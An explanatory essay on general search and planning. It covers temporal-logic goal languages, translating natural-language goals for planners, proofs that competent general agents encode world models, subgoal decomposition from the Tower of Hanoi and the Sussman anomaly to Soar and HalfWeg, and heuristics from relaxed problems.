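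A richer goal language can make planning harder in the worst case, depending on whether actions have predictable outcomes. De Giacomo and colleagues report that if every action has one certain outcome, planning for finite LTL goals is PSPACE-complete, the same as planning to reach a state. If actions have several possible outcomes, the worst-case time for finite LTL goals is doubly exponential in the length of the goal formula, whereas for reaching a state it is only polynomial in the goal.

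The way a language expresses goals also affects how long planning takes. De Giacomo and colleagues study a variant of LTL whose operators refer to the past, such as "once" and "since". It can express exactly the same goals as finite LTL, but planning in unpredictable worlds takes only singly exponential time in the worst case. This is because a planner can evaluate a formula about the past on the events so far, while a formula about the future depends on every way the events might continue. The researchers used this to translate past-tense goals into standard planning problems with little overhead, so existing planners can solve them without modification. However, the best known methods for converting formulas between the two versions can take triply exponential time, so users benefit only if they can state the goal in the past tense to begin with.

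*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) makes the same distinction between a goal's form and its meaning. In its example, "eat out less" and "cook at home more" are nearly the same goal, but the second is easier to plan from because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

Learners face a further problem because they have to discover how the world works. Suppose an agent can press either of two switches, and each press has a one-in-a-million chance of having an effect. The good switch opens the exit, and the bad one locks it permanently. The goal is F *exit*. An agent that keeps pressing the good switch is certain to succeed eventually. But after a thousand presses, the agent has only about a 0.1% chance of having seen either switch do anything, so it almost certainly can't tell which is which. No fixed number of presses is enough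 in general, because the chance of an effect could be smaller still. Yang and colleagues proved that the same difficulty affects every LTL goal whose truth isn't settled within a fixed number of steps. Discounted rewards avoid it because they give the distant future almost no weight, which is also why they can't express "never".

### Accepting a goal is not achieving it

A policy that ignores its goal input and always walks north still accepts all 1.07 billion three-stage goals. A general search process must also do well on the goals it accepts, which has to be measured separately from how many it accepts.

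Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer one. Their goals are LTL formulas built from "now", "next" and "eventually", put in sequence or joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and raise the alarm. They compare the agent's probability of achieving the goal with that of the best possible policy. An agent with failure rate δ must reach at least (1 − δ) times the best probability. If the best policy succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. This doesn't penalise an agent for goals that are simply hard, and it has to hold for every goal up to a given number of stages. (Richens and colleagues use it to prove that sufficiently competent agents must have learned a model of their environment.)

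Even an agent that achieves every goal in a rich language may be narrow. In the ten-room building, a program could store the shortest distance between each ordered pair of different rooms, which is 90 numbers. To solve a three-stage goal, it would try each combination of one acceptable room per stage, at most 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, and keep the one with the shortest total distance. This program could handle over a billion goals with 90 numbers and a short loop, but it would be useless in a different building. The number of expressible goals depends mostly on how the language combines its parts, and is a poor measure of how many different problems the search has to solve.

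### Goals in ordinary language

Natural language can express nearly any goal a person can think of, including all the examples above, and users can type any of these goals into a language model. But before a planner can search, a person or program has to translate the request into the planner's goal language, and that isn't always possible.

Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, used 90 goals from eight domains, four from planning competitions and four based on video games. Their colleagues wrote the goals, most of which came from people who had never used PDDL. Only 45 could be expressed for the planner. A request could fail because the formalism was too weak, the domain had no term for what the person wanted, a necessary object was missing, or the request was too ambiguous. Adding logical operators would not fix several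 of these failures. For example, a planner that supports all of LTL still can't accept "leave the lights off" if its domain description has no fact about lights.

Six language models from 2025 either translated the goal or replied that it couldn't be expressed, and they were right 92% to 96% of the time. Each model produced a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests that couldn't be expressed. These errors are worse than refusals because the planner will then find a correct plan for a goal the user didn't request. Such errors were much more common before Balyo and colleagues added examples of inexpressible goals to the prompt.

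Translating a whole problem, including its objects and starting state, is harder than translating only its goal. *Planetarium* (2024) found that 94.4% of the descriptions GPT-4o wrote looked valid, but only 24.8% were correct. Newer models are far stronger, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) identifies a difficulty that better translation doesn't remove. To verify that a formal goal matches what the user meant, a checker needs a correct formal version to compare it with, which is what the translation was supposed to provide.

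A language model that plans without a formal goal avoids having to translate the request into one, but loses the exact test of success that a formal goal provides. Anyone can check whether a robot's run so far has satisfied F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c. If the goal is "make this level more fun", two testers might look at the same result and disagree about whether the program misunderstood the goal, understood it and failed, or succeeded.

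## What must an agent know about its world to reach every goal in a wide class?

The program for the ten-room building couldn't have planned without its stored distances between rooms. Similarly, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent does well on enough goals, its choices must contain a world model, meaning information that predicts how the environment responds to actions.

Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people now use "world model" for everything from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of transition probabilities, with a known limit on their error. The transition probability p is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and a world model estimates it for every combination of s, a and s′.

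Their agent is a deterministic goal-conditioned policy, a fixed rule that chooses actions from the history so far and a goal supplied as input. It counts as general if its failure rate, relative to the best possible policy, is at most δ on every goal up to depth n, where depth is the number of stages. The world has to meet these conditions:

- It has finitely many states and at least two actions.
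- The transition probabilities never change.
- The agent always sees the current state.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps such as a switch that locks the exit permanently.

Given such an agent, an observer can estimate any transition probability p from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Nothing in the theorem depends on how anyone built or trained the agent.

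### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot's building has a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. The robot's goal is either to turn left now, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times, or to turn right now, then push it ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first move commits it to one alternative. After that, it can't improve its chances by being clever. It has to keep returning to the door and pushing, which it can always do because there are no traps and no time limit. So the best first move depends only on which count is more likely.

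| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An observer who doesn't know the door's probability can offer the bet with k = 0, then 1, and so on. An optimal robot switches from right to left at k = 3, and the observer estimates p as 3/10. This estimate is rough, because any p between about 0.26 and 0.35 would produce the same switch, but more pushes narrow the range. Each push adds two stages to the goal (getting to the door and getting the outcome) and the first turn adds one, so a goal with 50 pushes has a depth of 101.

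The switch point is less precise when the robot is less reliable. If δ = 0.5, the robot may take the worse alternative whenever that has at least half the chance of the better one. It can therefore choose either alternative at k = 2 and k = 3, but must choose the better one at k = 1 and k = 4. The switch can then come at 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate can be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

The observer recovers the whole model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. The proof uses only the agent's competence on these bets, although the definition requires competence on every goal up to depth n.

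### How accurate the model has to be

For a true probability of 0.5, the bound works out as follows.

| Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 101 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 10,001 | 0 | 0.007 |
| 10,001 | 0.99 | 0.071 |

The last row is surprising because an agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 10,001 reveals as much about this probability as a flawless agent at depth 101.

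An agent that can reach every goal in a wide class is hard to build because shortfalls multiply. If an agent has 95% of the best possible chance at one stage and repeats its mistake each time, then on a goal with 100 such stages it has about 0.6% of the best possible chance. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, proved that a non-optimal agent that chooses from the current state and goal alone can't keep its failure rate under any fixed bound below 1 at all goal depths. They therefore test one transition at a time. For example, their method could certify the login step for an online shopping agent that knows exactly how the login page responds but little about the rest of the site. The method needs the transition's true probability as an input, though, so someone must already know how that part of the world behaves.

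Even a flawless agent can be ignorant of rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives the general principle that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. A partial model may even be better than a full one. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, proved that agents which achieve intentions stated in language must have models of the relevant states and actions. In tabletop robotics tasks, searching with these partial models left fewer options to consider at each step and earned higher rewards than searching with full models.

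### Agents with only immediate goals

The argument fails for an agent whose goals all concern the next step. Suppose the goal is for a light to come on at once, and the agent can pull either of two levers. It needs to know which lever is more likely to work, but not how likely. If the levers are equally reliable, pulling the left one is optimal whether they work 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues proved that, in general, the choices of an agent that is optimal on every immediate goal do not constrain any single transition probability. The bets about the door avoid this problem because they compare two possible counts for the same action, and which count is more likely depends on p.

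A single long-term goal requires some information about the world. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), an optimal policy for one reward function contains N log M bits of information about a world with N states and M actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. The same world has 2,000 transition probabilities, which 46 bits couldn't specify even roughly. An agent needs the rest of the information only when it faces many goals, or bets like the ones above.

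### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tried their method on a randomly generated world of that size, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and they trained ten agents for each amount of experience. They then gave the agents either-or goals and estimated the transition probabilities from the answers. The mean errors included these:

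| Maximum depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals eventually stopped reducing the error, probably because the remaining error was in what the agents themselves had learned, which further questioning could not correct.

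The agents failed completely on some goals at every level of experience, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The estimates were still good when the average failure rate was low. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that assumes only a low average failure rate, which helps explain this result.

The test wasn't demanding, however, because the agents already had explicit models, which they had built from their experience and used to work out their answers. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model from an agent's behaviour, but not that an agent trained without a model will acquire one.

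In *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026), Letcher, Fellows and colleagues tested agents that have no explicit model of their world. These agents learn Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from each action in each state. In a maze with one exit, a square's value may depend only on its distance from the exit, so the value of a move doesn't show which of several equally distant squares it leads to. Adding a second goal elsewhere gives each square a second distance, which can distinguish some of those squares. With enough goals, only one model of the maze fits all the values.

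In a grid of four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered the model almost perfectly from one goal when every move had only one possible outcome. One goal is enough in that case if no two squares have the same value. They needed 4 goals when wind made the moves unreliable, and 20 when the agent sometimes teleported. Their method needs the Q-values, which an observer who sees only actions doesn't have.

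### Fewer goals and weaker assumptions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops two of the original assumptions and greatly reduces the number of goals an agent has to handle.

The original bets are enormous when written out in the goal language. "Exactly 25 openings in 50 pushes" becomes a list of about 126 trillion alternative sequences. Cifuentes allows only two sequences per goal. For example, the robot can turn left and have the door open on the next push, or turn right and have it stay shut for the next three pushes. With p = 0.3, these have chances of 0.30 and 0.34, so an optimal robot turns right. If the second alternative requires four failures, its chance falls to 0.24 and the robot turns left. From these two choices, an observer can infer that p is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

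Richens and colleagues had used questions of this type in their experiment, and Cifuentes proved that the error with them shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original theorem. The new class of goals is also far smaller. In a world with two states and two actions, Cifuentes's growth formulas give about 65,000 goals at depth 2, compared with roughly 10⁷⁷ for the original class.

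Cifuentes also covered agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 0.5. Above that the method fails, because a robot that tosses a coin to choose its first move always gets at least half the best possible chance of reaching the goal, and its choice reveals nothing. Randomness also weakens the guarantee. For a flawless agent with p = 0.5 and n = 101, the largest possible error is about 0.11, compared with 0.071 for a deterministic agent.

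The last extension is to worlds that the agent can't fully see. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states. The robot can therefore satisfy a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the robot observes, and everything looked alike, an optimal robot wouldn't need to know anything about the door. Nayebi reaches a weaker conclusion about partly hidden worlds, where different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations. To perform well there, an agent must remember whatever it needs to predict its observations, but its performance doesn't in general reveal the true transition probabilities. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of goal.

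### Information without search

A robot that can't tell where it is can still satisfy goals about a particular door by wandering. Cifuentes observes that the key goals don't require moving intelligently around the world, because without a time limit a random walk will eventually reach the door as often as necessary. The robot does all its thinking at the first step, when it works out which alternative is likelier. Cifuentes suspects that the result might fail if delay carried a penalty.

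So a machine could win every bet in the proof with a table of probabilities, some arithmetic and a random walk, and still navigate very badly. An agent that met the full definition would have to navigate much better, since some goals require reaching a particular state at the very next step, and one wrong move can make them fail. But the proof doesn't use that ability, because the bets alone are enough to infer a world model.

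Richens and colleagues say they have shown only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. If someone worked out the best action for every goal up to depth n, in every state and at every stage of progress, and wrote these actions in a table, an agent that just looked up its next move would have a failure rate of zero. An observer could recover the transition probabilities by offering the agent bets. But the agent would do no searching, at least in Sourbut's sense of weighing options, because whoever compiled the table had already done it.

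In a more realistic experiment, Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move a simulated robot arm to target positions, using only four goals, and extracted a model from its Q-values. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model, and these were close to optimal at a different task, reaching particular angular velocities. The original agent's Q-values therefore contained most of the information the new task required, but the researchers had to extract it and run a separate training process to turn it into behaviour.

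Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This seems right if it means that an agent needs information about how its world works to reach a wide range of long-term goals. It does not imply that such an agent must contain a separate model, or a search process that consults one.

### A second world

The theorem also applies only to a single world whose rules never change. Zhu's definition of a generalist agent requires good performance across environments as well as tasks. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

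The argument depends on cause and effect. Suppose a heater's indicator light and its warmth always come on together. An agent that knows which actions produce both can achieve every possible goal in that room without learning whether one causes the other. If someone then removes the bulb, the agent needs to know whether the heater will still work. It can't work this out from the old transition probabilities, because they would be the same whichever way the causation ran.

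An agent that moves between worlds may also have to work out which one it is in. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) studied agents that are not told this. For example, two buildings might have identical-looking junctions, with the exit to the left in one and to the right in the other. A robot with a perfect model of both could still go the wrong way if it didn't know which building it was in. Yamin and colleagues proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both buildings must reach the junction with different memories in each, so it has to notice and remember some clue about the building before it gets there.

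## What does breaking a problem into subgoals contribute?

An agent that knows how its world works still has to find a plan, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length. The agent can keep the work manageable by choosing subgoals, which are intermediate goals that lead towards the main goal, and planning for each separately. A process that does this needs some generality, because it has to pursue each subgoal as well as the main goal.

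### A procedure that calls itself

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, discs of different sizes sit on peg A with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move them all to peg C. There is one spare peg, B. The player moves one disc at a time and can never put a larger disc on a smaller one. This procedure moves a stack of any height from one peg to another:

1. Move every disc except the largest to the spare peg, using this same procedure.
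2. Move the largest disc to the destination.
3. Move the other discs from the spare peg to the destination, using this same procedure.

If the stack has only one disc, steps 1 and 3 have nothing to do. With three discs, the procedure gives seven moves.

| Subgoal | Moves |
| --- | --- |
| Two smaller discs from A to B | small to C, medium to B, small to B |
| Largest disc from A to C | large to C |
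| Two smaller discs from B to C | small to A, medium to C, small to C |

The procedure calls itself with B as the destination, and then again with C. If its destination were always C, it could only move the two smaller discs to C, where they would block the largest disc. So a procedure that solves the puzzle by calling itself has to take the destination as an input, which makes it retargetable.

Wentworth argues that the same is true of search in general. Getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento on the way to Seattle is itself a route-finding problem, so the same algorithm can solve it. He uses this to argue that training will tend to produce retargetable search, because training favours compact solutions and one procedure that works on every subproblem is more compact than a separate procedure for each. The Tower of Hanoi would need only six separate procedures, one for each ordered pair of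 pegs, but a map with 100 cities would need 9,900. *Searching for Search* adds that the same argument applies even to a system trained on a single goal, if it splits problems into subgoals, because those subgoals differ from one another.

Ivan Vendrov argued in a comment on Wentworth's post that the recursion argument applies only to recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has its own weights, so the model would have to learn a separate copy of a subroutine for each point in a prediction where it needs one. This matters less for a model that writes out its reasoning, since it runs the same weights again for every word. Vendrov also doubted that training favours compact solutions. He thought it favours small weights, which isn't obviously the same thing, though Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two might be nearly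 equivalent. The Tower of Hanoi example shows that recursive search needs retargetability, but not that training will produce recursive search.

### How much work subgoals save

Suppose a planner has b options at each step and the solution is d steps away. A blind search examines about b^d sequences of actions. If the planner knows k evenly spaced subgoals, the last of which is the goal itself, it needs only k short searches, which cost about

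k × b^(d/k)

With b = 3, d = 12 and k = 4, blind search examines 531,441 sequences, while searching between subgoals examines 4 × 27 = 108. Subgoals are often slightly out of the way, but even if they lengthen the path from 12 steps to 16, the search examines 4 × 81 = 324 sequences, about 1,600 times fewer than blind search.

The saving grows with the length of the problem. If the subgoals stay three steps apart, a 24-step problem requires examining 216 sequences, compared with about 282 billion for blind search. In *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, Montgomery and Durfee (1993) credit Richard Korf and Craig Knoblock with showing that the amount of search can fall from exponential to linear in this way. Montgomery and Durfee extended the result to several agents working at once, which can reduce the time to logarithmic. In the 12-step example, four agents could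 search the four gaps at the same time, finishing in the time one agent takes to examine 27 sequences.

These figures overstate the usual benefit of subgoals, because few planners search the whole space blindly. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, Knoblock (1990) found an exponential saving compared with breadth-first search, which examines the entire space. The saving was smaller compared with depth-first search, which follows one line of moves until it fails, and it depended on how much backtracking the problem required. The figures also assume that the planner already has good subgoals and can achieve them one at a time. *A Theory of Abstraction for Hierarchical Planning* acknowledges that such assumptions are difficult to guarantee in general.

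### Subgoals that undo one another

The best-known example of interfering subgoals is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Block C is on top of block A, and block B is on the table beside them. A robot can move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and these two conditions are the obvious subgoals.

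Suppose the robot starts with "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now it needs B on C, but A is on top of B, so it has to take A off, which undoes the first subgoal. It then puts B on C and A back on B, for a total of five moves.

Starting with "B on C" is worse. The robot puts B on C in one move, but A is now at the bottom of the stack. To reach A, it has to take off B and then C, which undoes the subgoal it just achieved. If it then puts A on B, it is in the same position as before and needs three more moves, for a total of seven.

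The best plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The first move clears A, which is a step toward "A on B". The second achieves the other subgoal, "B on C", and the third completes "A on B". A planner that finishes one subgoal before starting the next can't find this plan, whichever subgoal it starts with.

Pollock notes in *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* that a planner usually has to plan separately for the parts of a goal, and that the separate plans can interfere destructively when combined. With blocks, this interference wastes a few moves. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse, a box pushed into the wrong corner cannot be moved out, so achieving one subgoal carelessly can make the level impossible.

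Interference also reduces the saving in search. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, point out that if several gaps between subgoals interact, the planner has to solve them together. In the 12-step example, if two of the four three-step gaps interact, they become one six-step search with 729 possible sequences, and the total rises from 108 to 783. If all four interact, the total returns to 531,441.

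The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because a large disc never obstructs a smaller one, so the two smaller discs can move freely while the largest stays where it is. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that solving a Rubik's Cube, by contrast, commonly involves temporary disorder, so a greedy rule that always tries to improve the cube's appearance won't work.

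### The cost of finding good subgoals

A planner can solve a simplified version of the problem that ignores some details, then use the steps of that solution as subgoals. But there may be no way to follow that plan once the details are restored. For example, a route planner that ignores timetables might choose an island as a stopping point on a night with no ferry.

A planner can try some useless sets of subgoals and still do less work than blind search. In the 12-step example, trying one set of four subgoals takes at most 108 units of work if the planner abandons any gap it can't cross in three steps. It could therefore try more than 4,900 useless sets before doing as much work as blind search. On a four-step problem with two subgoals, each attempt takes 18 units and blind search takes only 81, so by the fifth set the planner would have done more work than blind search. Bacchus and Yang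 report that in experiments with two hierarchical planners, simplification helped only when most simplified plans could be completed. When they couldn't, it sometimes made the planner slower.

Knoblock (1994) showed in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* that a program can automatically choose what to ignore. His program, ALPINE, uses the descriptions of a domain and a particular problem to work out which facts can wait until later without disturbing what the planner has already achieved. For example, if a robot has to move boxes between rooms, ALPINE treats the doors as a detail because the robot can open them on the way, but it doesn't do so if the goal is to have a certain door open or shut. The same domain can therefore need different decompositions for different goals.

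ALPINE took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds per problem across the Tower of Hanoi, two robot domains and machine-shop scheduling. It helped a planner find shorter solutions with much less search, and the planner did about as well as with hand-written advice. ALPINE guarantees that later steps won't disturb earlier ones, but not that a simplified plan can be completed.

Simpler methods can work when the subgoals are easy. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner found that in many benchmark domains a planner can make any single fact true in low polynomial time. They used one blind-search procedure both to split a goal into such facts and to achieve them. This procedure needs no domain-specific guidance, but it may have succeeded partly because those benchmarks are easy.

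### Soar's subgoals and chunks

GPS, with its means-ends analysis, set up subgoals to reduce differences or to meet an operator's conditions. Newell later helped to build Soar, a problem-solving program that can set up a subgoal for any decision it can't make. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987), in *SOAR*, explain how it works. Soar keeps its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. Before each decision, every rule that applies adds facts or preferences, such as "this move is better than that one", and a fixed procedure uses the preferences to choose what to do next. If they don't settle the matter, Soar has reached one of four kinds of impasse:

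- **Tie:** there are several options and no preference between them.
- **Conflict:** the preferences contradict each other.
- **No change:** the decision procedure has nothing new to select, often because Soar has chosen an action but has no rule for carrying it out.
- **Rejection:** the rules have ruled out every option.

Soar then automatically creates the subgoal of resolving the impasse. In the eight puzzle, where a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three board, Soar might have three possible moves and no preference among them. Its subgoal is then to choose one. It tries each move in its working memory and scores it 1 if it puts a tile in its correct place, −1 if it takes a tile out of its correct place, and 0 otherwise. The scores produce a preference, which resolves the impasse and ends the subgoal. If Soar couldn't compute a score directly, that would be a new impasse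 with its own subgoal.

Soar also stores the result as a new rule, called a chunk, so that it won't need the subgoal next time. The rule's conditions include only the facts that affected the result, and variables replace the particular objects. One chunk from the eight puzzle gives a score of 1 to any move that puts a tile where it belongs, whichever tile it is and wherever the others are.

Newell and colleagues tested chunking on the eight puzzle and on configuring computers for customers.

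| Task | Without learning | Learning during the task | Same task again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight puzzle (states examined) | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Computer configuration (decision cycles) | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |

The middle column is more interesting than the last, which mostly shows that Soar reuses stored answers. Chunks learned early in a problem were already useful later in the same problem. In a test of transfer between problems, Soar first solved an eight puzzle with a different start and goal. It then needed 16 states to solve the original problem, compared with 20 without the practice.

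That is real transfer, but from only one pair of problems in one domain. A later version of the configuration program processed 15 typical orders. The first pass with learning reduced the number of decisions by 14% on average, mainly because of learning within each order. Transfer between orders was small, and it was sometimes harmful because overly general chunks led the search the wrong way. After two rounds of learning, the total number of decisions had fallen by 84%, but this was measured on the same 15 orders.

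Chunks from the smallest subgoals were the most reusable. A rule for fitting one module into a slot can help with many orders, but a rule for filling a whole cabinet helps only if another order needs nearly the same cabinet.

The encoding also affected what Soar could reuse. In one experiment, Soar learned the eight puzzle through a series of subgoals: put the blank in place, then the blank and tile 1, then the blank and tiles 1 and 2, and so on. Each subgoal includes the earlier ones, so Soar can move tile 1 out of place as long as it puts the tile back. This series requires 35 stored sequences of moves, which would take 170 rules if no rules were shared. Soar needed only 112 because some rules served several sequences. When the researchers described tiles by their positions relative to one another and to their destinations, Soar needed 61, and what it learned about placing tile 3 also worked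 for tile 5 on a rotated part of the board.

### Learned subgoals

Newer systems train neural networks to propose subgoals. Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (*Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, 2021) trained a generator to suggest several subgoals that are achievable and closer to the solution. The method in *Fast and Precise* (2022) proposes subgoals at different distances, so the search can take long steps through easy parts of a problem and short steps through difficult parts. A second component quickly discards subgoals that look unreachable.

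According to *Fast and Precise*, subgoals allow deeper search on the same budget and reduce the harm from approximation errors. The second advantage can be very large, because small errors compound over a long plan. If a learned policy gets each of 100 steps right 95% of the time but can check only the final result, it will take around 17,000 steps on average to succeed. If it can check its position every five steps and return to the last subgoal after a mistake, it will take only about 130.

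Pastukhov (2025), in *Solving Sokoban using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Landmarks*, built HalfWeg, a six-level system whose subgoals have subgoals of their own. The lowest level outputs up to four actions. Each higher level generates a halfway position and calls the level below twice, first to plan a path to that position and then to plan from there to the target. A top-level plan therefore takes 32 calls to the lowest level and can contain up to 128 actions.

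For this to work, each level of recursion has to plan from any position to any other, so Pastukhov trained HalfWeg on that broader task and not just on finishing Sokoban puzzles. This links recursion to retargetability in a trained system, but Pastukhov designed the link, so it isn't evidence that the link would emerge from training.

Pastukhov tested HalfWeg on unseen Sokoban levels with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. A target position has to include the player's final location, but a Sokoban level doesn't specify one, so he tried both a single random location and every possible location.

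| Method | Levels solved | Average solution length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plan, for one final player position | 12.9% | 66 |
| One plan for each possible final position | 46% | 103 |
| The same, with a search over 100 random subgoals for each | 79.4% | 189 |
| The same, with 1,000 random subgoals | 90.2% | 215 |

Without the extra search, the system did worse when it used fewer levels of the hierarchy. It solved 31.3% of problems when it started one level lower and 10.6% when it started two levels lower. In both cases, it still tried every final position. This comparison probably overstates the value of the subgoals themselves, because removing a level also halves the longest possible plan.

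HalfWeg trained only on levels with four boxes, but it solved between 73% and 94% of a new set of levels with one to nine boxes. The new levels were fairly easy, since the solutions from the program that generated them averaged 12 to 23 steps. HalfWeg's solutions averaged around 100. With a single box, it averaged 115 steps where about 12 were enough, a much larger detour than in the 12-step example.

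### Leaving room for the other subgoals

The Sussman anomaly suggests that "A on B" was an incomplete instruction. The robot needed something more like "put A on B without making it harder to get B onto C". In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that subgoals generally come with unstated conditions of this kind.

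In one example, somebody wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. She doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But she has no cocoa powder, and while she is getting some, she very much needs the oven to survive and the eggs to stay unbroken. Getting cocoa is a subgoal, so she has to do it without making the other subgoals much harder.

The conditions are broader in a restaurant, where a chef baking a cake doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order. She should avoid wasting ingredients or ruining tools that many different dishes might need. She also shares the kitchen, so she should put the eggs back where her colleagues will look for them. Wentworth and Lorell think AI systems whose goals were all of this kind might be safer, because they would avoid obstructing other people and make their actions easy to follow. They also suggest that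 a general-purpose mind might not need a special kind of top-level goal, since it has to handle subgoals anyway.

The argument is strongest for agents that share a final goal. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the chef might be happy to cause problems for a taxi driver in another city. They hope she would also consider strangers if she protected resources that are useful for almost any goal, but they offer this as a research direction and haven't tested it.

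For search, their point means naming a target state is often not enough to specify a subgoal. A planner that calls itself on "get cocoa" also needs to pass on "without breaking the eggs", so its goal language must be able to express such conditions. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* makes a related point about long chains of subgoals. Pursuing a subgoal far down the chain already requires avoiding damage to all the goals above it, so replacing the final goal adds little work. Most of the effort goes into problems such as how to build a factory, whatever the factory is for.

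### Fixed recipes and new decompositions

A program can use subgoals and still be narrow. The recursive Tower of Hanoi procedure accepts any destination and any number of discs, but it is useless for other problems because its programmer worked out the decomposition in advance. The use of subgoals is therefore weaker evidence of generality than whether the program finds the decomposition while working on the problem and whether the parts are useful for other problems.

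| Program | Where the decomposition comes from | What else the parts can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi procedure | The programmer | Other pegs and numbers of discs |
| R1 | Its designers, who set out about 321 subtasks | Other computer orders |
| Soar | Impasses during the task | Similar tasks, and later parts of the same task |
| ALPINE | A calculation for each problem | The method works in other domains, but each decomposition suits one problem |
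| HalfWeg | A trained network, for each position | Other Sokoban positions |

Soar's designers imitated R1, a commercial program for configuring computers. R1 relied on its prepared subtasks and searched as little as possible, while Soar could fall back on search whenever its rules weren't enough. But people had also designed Soar's nine "problem spaces" for the configuration task, such as "configure cabinet" and "configure module". They largely set the overall structure, and Soar determined when it needed each problem space.

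Recursion also requires a search to handle many goals, but only within the same world. A subgoal in Sokoban is another Sokoban position, so using subgoals doesn't require a search to handle any other game. HalfWeg can aim for any arrangement of boxes, but it would need new training to play a different game.

It can be hard to tell whether a language model has found a decomposition or remembered one. *CubeBench* (2025) tests AI agents on Rubik's Cube. A simplistic reward misled one of them, which succeeded only after it ignored the reward and set its own subgoals. Another agent tried a systematic search, then switched to the Beginner's Method, a standard recipe that people use to solve the cube in stages.

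One way to test whether a program works out its subgoals from the rules or has only memorised them is to change the rules so that the usual procedure fails. In the Tower of Hanoi, suppose discs can no longer move directly between A and C. Step 2 of the usual procedure is now illegal when the destination is C. The largest disc has to stop at B, so the smaller discs must go to C, return to A, and then go to C again. Three discs take 26 moves instead of seven. A program that had only memorised the usual subgoals would fail, but one that works them out could still find a solution.

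## How can a search be efficient without heuristics written for one domain?

Subgoals shorten a search, but the planner still needs heuristics to decide what to try first on the way to each one. Most heuristics are specialised, and if somebody has to write new ones for every kind of problem, a search process is only as general as its collection of heuristics.

Wentworth gives two reasons to think a search can rely on heuristics and still be general. First, general methods exist for generating heuristics from a description of the problem. Second, heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal, so a modest number of them can serve many goals.

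### Ignoring the walls of a maze

Relaxation is the best-understood method for generating heuristics. The planner drops some of the problem's constraints, solves the simpler version, and uses that solution to guide its search on the original problem.

In Wentworth's maze example, the planner ignores the walls. The shortest path to the exit is then a straight line, so the planner first explores directions that reduce the straight-line distance. The airline distance in A* similarly ignores the constraint that cars have to stay on roads. Dropping a constraint never makes the best route longer, so an exact solution to the relaxed problem never overestimates the real distance. A* returns a shortest route under this condition.

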